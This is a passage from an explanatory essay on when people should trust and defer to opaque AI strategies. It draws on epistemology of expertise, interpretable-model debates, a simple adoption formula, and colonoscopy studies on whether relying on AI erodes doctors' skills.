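Students in another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Two factors affect the wheel's speed: weights close to the axle make it easier to spin, and an off-centre weight can give it a better start. Only 6 of the 56 theories that students inherited covered both. Students who inherited a theory about one factor experimented less with the other and became worse at predicting its effect. A partly correct explanation can therefore hinder learning, and explanations from an AI's developers could do the same.

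The experiment doesn't show that understanding is useless. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved in it, points out in Scientific American that the students avoided arrangements that would obviously slow the wheel. Even a vague understanding of the problem therefore saved them many wasted attempts.

### What made this reliance safe

The students could safely build on wheels they didn't understand because every wheel ran on the same track, they learned its speed within a minute, and a bad wheel wasted only one attempt. The harm from badly prepared cassava doesn't show up so quickly. On Henrich's account, the Tukanoans developed their method over many generations, as people who prepared the root well stayed healthier and others copied them. Methods spread slowly, so a harmful change would have hurt one village while its neighbours kept the old method.

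A practice can last a long time without working. Doctors bled patients for some two thousand years because most patients recovered or died for other reasons and nobody compared them with similar patients who had not been bled. A good method can also fail in a new place or when people adopt only part of it. Portuguese traders took cassava to Africa about four hundred years ago without the Amazonian way of preparing it, and some communities there still suffer from chronic cyanide poisoning.

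Machine-discovered strategies have some of these protections but not others. Ataraxos went through more trial and error than any human tradition, but only against itself. The AI Clinician learned to treat sepsis from old patient records, without choosing any of the doses itself.

New strategies also spread much faster than cassava recipes did. Go professionals changed their favourite corner patterns soon after they got superhuman engines. A software update could change the recommended doses in a hundred hospitals overnight. If it contained a mistake, none of those hospitals would still be using the old doses, whereas a village that adopted a bad cassava recipe could have neighbours still using the old one. Hospitals can recreate that protection by introducing a strategy gradually and keeping some patients on usual care, as in a randomised trial.

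### How a novice can judge an expert

Few people have time to run a trial before they take advice, so they have to judge the adviser. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about something she can't assess herself. She can watch how well each answers the other's arguments, ask what other experts think, and check the two experts' credentials and their financial or personal interests. Goldman thinks the two experts' past records may be the best evidence.

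A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of the next solar eclipse can still check whether it happens on the predicted day. If the astronomer keeps being right, the novice has good reason to trust the next prediction. Go programs pass this kind of test, since anyone who knows the rules can see who won.

Goldman also warns against judging a claim by how many people agree with it. If a guru's followers would agree with whatever he said, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. The same is true of agreement among a thousand copies of one network, and partly true of agreement among different Go engines that share a flaw.

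Judging a record can itself take expertise. The AI Clinician's high score is only an estimate, though it looks like a record of success, and it took specialists to show how fragile it was. Goldman answers that some results eventually become plain to everyone, as the eclipse does. He is right, but this helps only in fields that have such results. Elsewhere, a novice depends on independent experts to interpret the record, but much of what the public knows about AI systems comes from the companies that sell them.

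#### Should the adviser's view replace one's own?

Suppose a novice has found a reliable adviser but still disagrees with it. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace the novice's own reasons on the question rather than be weighed alongside them. Zagzebski adapts this idea, called *preemption*, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority.

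Overruling a more accurate machine can make a person less accurate. If a machine answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70 correctly, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 34 questions, and the machine will be right on 27 of those. If the person always accepts the machine's answer, she gets 90 right. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 80.

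Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption leaves people defenceless against an authority's outrageous claims, because they have set aside their own reasons for doubt. She prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are strong evidence to weigh with everything else. Zagzebski can reply that an outrageous claim gives people a reason to stop regarding its source as an authority. But this reply concedes much of Lackey's point, because people have to consult their own view of the matter to recognise the claim as outrageous.

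By the same arithmetic, if the person overrules the machine only when she sees a plain mistake, and this corrects four of its seven errors but spoils one correct answer, she gets 93 right, which is better than either could do alone. An amateur who sees KataGo ignoring a ring of stones has spotted such a mistake. But the review by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that people often misjudge when to overrule. A sensible compromise is to defer by default and overrule only for kinds of error that people have shown they can recognise.

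#### Can a machine be an authority at all?

Zagzebski was writing about people, and Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that an AI system cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate it is. They draw on virtue epistemology, which ties knowledge to the intellectual abilities and character of the knower. If they are right, high accuracy does not by itself oblige anyone to rely on a system's predictions. They still allow AI a weak form of authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a summary from IBME at the University of Zurich.

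In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald instead revises the concept of authority so that a system can fill the role without holding beliefs or intending to tell anyone anything. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, objects that adapting human concepts to AI in this way does little to answer the important questions.

That objection has some merit. Although a thermometer has no beliefs or intellectual virtues, people rightly act on its reading because they know how accurate it is and when it goes wrong. The same information about an AI system would justify acting on its advice, whether or not philosophers call it an authority. But Ferrario and colleagues are right that a machine differs from a good human expert. The expert may notice that a case is strange and say so, while someone else may have to notice when people rely on a machine.

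### Opacity and the record of a process

Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity in 2009, writing about computer simulations in science. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person if she does not know every element of it that matters for justifying the result. It is *essentially* opaque if, given her nature, she could never know them all. A long calculation may be opaque only because nobody has gone through it, but a neural network with billions of parameters is probably essentially opaque to any human.

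Human experts can't fully explain their judgments either. A doctor can't list everything that made her feel a patient was about to get worse. People can question her about it, which they can't do with a network's list of numbers, but her answers may not be the real reasons. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position.

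So opacity alone can't be a reason to reject a result. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in trusting an opaque process if it reliably produces correct results. They list four ways to establish this:

- checking that the program does what its designers intended and that its output matches reality;
- checking that small changes in the assumptions don't change the answer;
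- looking at the history of similar methods, including their failures;
- drawing on the judgement of experts in the field.

It is hard to say what the process is reliable at, because every case belongs to many categories and reliability differs between them. Philosophers call this the generality problem. KataGo, for example, is reliable at Go positions in general but not at those with a ring of stones, so someone who knows only that it is reliable in general will wrongly trust it in those positions too.

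Durán and Formanek's list offers a partial answer. It includes testing the effect of small changes, which is how Wang and colleagues exposed KataGo's trouble with closed rings, and keeping a history of failures, which shows users which categories to treat separately. But testers can examine only the categories they have thought of. Understanding helps here because a person who knows why a strategy works can often predict where it will fail. For example, a driver who knows that school traffic blocks the main road can predict, without collecting data, that the road will be clearer during the holidays.

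### Tested accuracy or a model people can read

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the bioethicist Alex John London argues that medicine should put tested accuracy before explanation. Doctors have long prescribed drugs such as aspirin and lithium because there was evidence that they worked, without knowing how. London adds that medical theories are often wrong or incomplete, so a treatment that makes sense in theory may still be harmful.

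People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die. Two drugs were known to suppress these beats, so doctors had a clear explanation of why the drugs should save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose results appeared in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against the common practice of building an opaque model and then a second, simpler one to explain it. If the explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which those are. She prefers a single model that people can read.

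Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for data in the form of meaningful facts about a person. Some American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS, whose formula is secret, to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues found a rule that was about as accurate. It predicts another arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
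- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

A defendant can check whether a court has applied this rule correctly, and a legislator can object to its use of sex or age.

#### Asthma and pneumonia

The best case for readable models comes from Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), who worked on predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A model they could read counted asthma as *lowering* the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in great danger. More tests on similar records would not have exposed the problem, because the prediction was accurate on those records.

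London could reply that the tests measured the wrong thing. A hospital wants to know what happens to patients when it follows the model, and only a trial of the decision itself can show that. This is correct, but it would be much better to discover the asthma rule by reading the model than from patients' deaths in a trial.

The people who spotted the asthma problem were specialists looking for problems. Other people who can see how a model works don't always notice such mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices using a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large errors, apparently because the extra information distracted them.

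Some strategies, such as the one behind AlphaZero's 9.Bg5, may also have no short version. Researchers find a short version of others only after studying the opaque system, as they did with the simple rule for the shared pool.

Rudin's advice is therefore a good place to start, since looking for a readable model is a small burden compared with the harm that a hidden error can do. London's argument becomes stronger when the search finds no readable model as accurate as the opaque one. If the opaque model is right about 920 patients in 1,000 and the best readable one about 900, choosing the readable one means 20 more wrong answers. That is worthwhile only if being able to read the model lets people prevent at least 20 similarly serious errors, which a hospital can test.

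### What people are owed when a machine decides about them

Patients and doctors usually want the same result, so evidence that a treatment works may be all a patient needs. People dealing with a welfare office or an employer can't assume that they share the same goals. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations from institutions that make important decisions about them, because they need to be able to speak up for their own interests.

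Suppose a program refuses a woman housing benefit and the office can't say why. She doesn't know whether to correct a mistake in her file, change something about her situation, or appeal because the rule itself is unfair. Knowing that the program is right 95% of the time doesn't help her much, and even if the refusal is correct, she can't plan around it.

Officials may object that explanations help people cheat, since a fraudster who knows which facts trigger an inspection will avoid them. But Vredenburgh's argument doesn't require an office to publish every detail. The woman needs to know which rule the office applied and which facts about her it used, and this usually helps an honest applicant much more than a fraudster. Where the office can't tell her this without also showing people how to cheat, an independent tribunal could examine the explanation on her behalf.

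#### Consent

A patient can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it works, provided someone has told her the risks and alternatives. By the same standard, a patient offered an AI's treatment plan should be told that it came from an AI, how well the AI did in tests, and whether those tests included patients like her. An explanation of how the AI works internally would not help her decide.

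Better information doesn't solve every problem with consent. People in septic shock are often too ill to decide anything, so relatives or an ethics committee have to act for them. People can also be harmed by strategies that others chose, as when a navigation app sends hundreds of its users through a housing estate every morning without the residents' consent.

#### Responsibility

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. Their makers can't foresee what they will do and their users can't control it, so it seems unfair to blame either for the harm the machines cause.

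The gap in responsibility looks smaller once we ask who decided to use the machine. A hospital that gives patients an untested drug can't foresee who will react badly, but it is responsible for skipping the tests. It is equally responsible for adopting an untested dosing program, and the program's maker is responsible for being honest about where it works.

A more practical danger is that people will blame whoever was nearest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a doctor must approve 200 machine-chosen doses a day and has no means of checking them, her approval protects the hospital from liability more than it protects patients. She should answer for mistakes she could have caught, such as a dose ten times too high. Those who can test the system, limit its use and switch it off should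 answer for the rest.

### A simple rule for adoption

A small formula helps to show how the gains and risks fit together. It is an illustration rather than an established rule. Let *g* be the gain from a strategy inside its tested range, *L* the loss outside it, and *p* the probability that the new setting turns out to lie outside. On average, adopting the strategy pays if

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*

which is the same as *p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*).

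Suppose a hospital would gain 2 units by using a dosing policy on its next 1,000 patients if they resemble those in the tests, and would lose 30 units if they don't. The policy is worth adopting only if *p*, the probability that they don't, is below 2/32, or 6.25%. The potential loss is 15 times the gain, so the hospital has to be fairly sure that its patients resemble those in the tests.

#### Trying it on a few patients first

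The hospital can do better by using the policy on 100 patients and stopping if it goes badly. If the policy doesn't suit the hospital, it loses about 3 units instead of 30. If it does, the hospital carries on and still gains 2 units in total. These are the average results:

| Chance of being outside the tested range | All 1,000 patients at once | 100 patients first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.4 | +1.75 |
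| 10% | −1.2 | +1.5 |
| 20% | −4.4 | +1.0 |
| 40% | −10.8 | 0 |

The trial raises the acceptable risk from 6.25% to 40%, so people can be much bolder with strategies they don't understand if they can start small and turn back.

This depends on detecting the harm in time. If a trial of 100 patients has only an even chance of detecting a failure, the expected loss is 16.5 units and the threshold falls to about 11%. If the harm takes years to appear, as cyanide damage does, a short trial will miss it and the threshold returns to 6.25%.

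#### What the formula leaves out

The hospital does not know *p*. If the policy had already worked in 47 similar hospitals without a failure, the hospital could be about 95% confident that *p* was below 6.25%. Few new strategies have such a record, and the calculation assumes that the next hospital resembles the earlier ones, which is uncertain. An opponent can also deliberately raise *p*, as KataGo's attackers did.

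The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A policy could save two mildly ill patients for every very sick one it harms, and the total would not show this. Averages are also a poor guide when a loss would be permanent or shared by everyone. If a thousand hospitals each take an independent 1% risk, about ten should be expected to fail, and the others can help. If they all use the same program, they may all fail together.

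How an AI's strategy compares with current practice can also change over time. If people lose the ability to do the work themselves, a later failure does more harm than the same failure would have done at the start.

### What deferring does to skill

The clearest warning of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

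Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the system was on some days and off others. The study covered 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI | Examinations | Detection rate |
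|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and suggested that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

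#### Reasons for doubt

The detection rate in the last row of the table is well below what earlier randomised trials would suggest. Those trials found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points, so if the doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill, they should have found adenomas more often with the system on than they originally did without it. Instead, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is not reliably different from the original 28.4%.

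One possible explanation is that the patients had changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed up appointments for people on the waiting list. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, or the doctors may have hurried, though the study has no data on how long they spent looking. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also urges caution about blaming AI alone.

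Doctors with an average of 27 years' experience are also unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise an adenoma. If AI did cause the fall, they more likely paid less attention. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI, however, did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, although gains from three years of ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss of skill.

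Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

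Neither group showed a clear loss or gain of skill between the first and last periods. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period, so the result for that group is uncertain.

The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had lost the AI permanently, while the Polish doctors knew they would have it back in a day or two. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the system. Training may also matter. In a small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later examinations than those who had trained without it.

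The benefit is uncertain too. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection leads to fewer cancers or deaths.

#### How a whole profession could get stuck

Studies of a few months or years can't show what happens if most people in a field stop practising. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, explore this with a mathematical model. Each person either works alone or uses AI:

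- result of working alone = *b*ₕ × *s*
- result of using AI = *b*ₐ − *c* × *x*

Here *s* is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, and *x* is the share of people using AI. The numbers *b*ₕ and *b*ₐ are the values of working alone and working with AI, and *c* is the penalty for producing much the same work as other AI users. Skill rises towards 1 when a person works alone and falls towards a minimum when they use AI. People tend to imitate those who get better results.

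Suppose *b*ₕ is 1, *b*ₐ is 0.6, *c* is 0.25 and the minimum skill is 0. If nobody uses AI, everyone is fully skilled and gets 1, so nobody gains by switching to AI for 0.6. If everybody uses AI, each person gets 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, but someone who went back to working alone would have no skill left and would at first get 0. So everyone keeps using AI, even though they would all be better off if they had kept practising.

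Switching to AI is easier than switching back. In the simplest version of the model, a skilled population adopts AI when *b*ₐ rises to about 0.93, but doesn't give it up until *b*ₐ falls to about 0.33. The trap is smaller when the model tracks each person's skill separately and people stick with one way of working for a long time, because those who never adopted AI remain skilled and others can see how well they do. But the population may then split. An average skill of 0.6 can mean that everyone is fairly competent, or that 60% are experts and 40% can do almost nothing unaided.

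Frigerio and colleagues assume that using AI erodes skill, so their model can't be evidence that it does, and the Norwegian results are a reason to doubt the assumption for colonoscopy. They also assume that the quality of the AI stays fixed and that people can recover lost skills simply by practising again. They present the model's results as consequences of these assumptions, not as forecasts. The model may be too optimistic about medicine because it includes a penalty for unoriginal work, which discourages people from adopting AI. A doctor loses nothing by finding the same adenoma that a colleague would have found, so the penalty would hardly discourage adoption in a hospital.

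Losing skill would matter most to people who need to check the AI. Amateurs can see that KataGo's ring of stones is in danger because they still count liberties for themselves. Someone who had always relied on KataGo would have only its mistaken estimate of the position.

In the model, the best protection is to keep some practice in AI-assisted work, which raises the minimum skill and can remove the trap. Airlines have a similar problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI in almost half their examinations. If their decline was real, unaided practice was not enough to prevent it, and hospitals would also need to track each doctor's unaided detection rate and tell them when it starts to fall.
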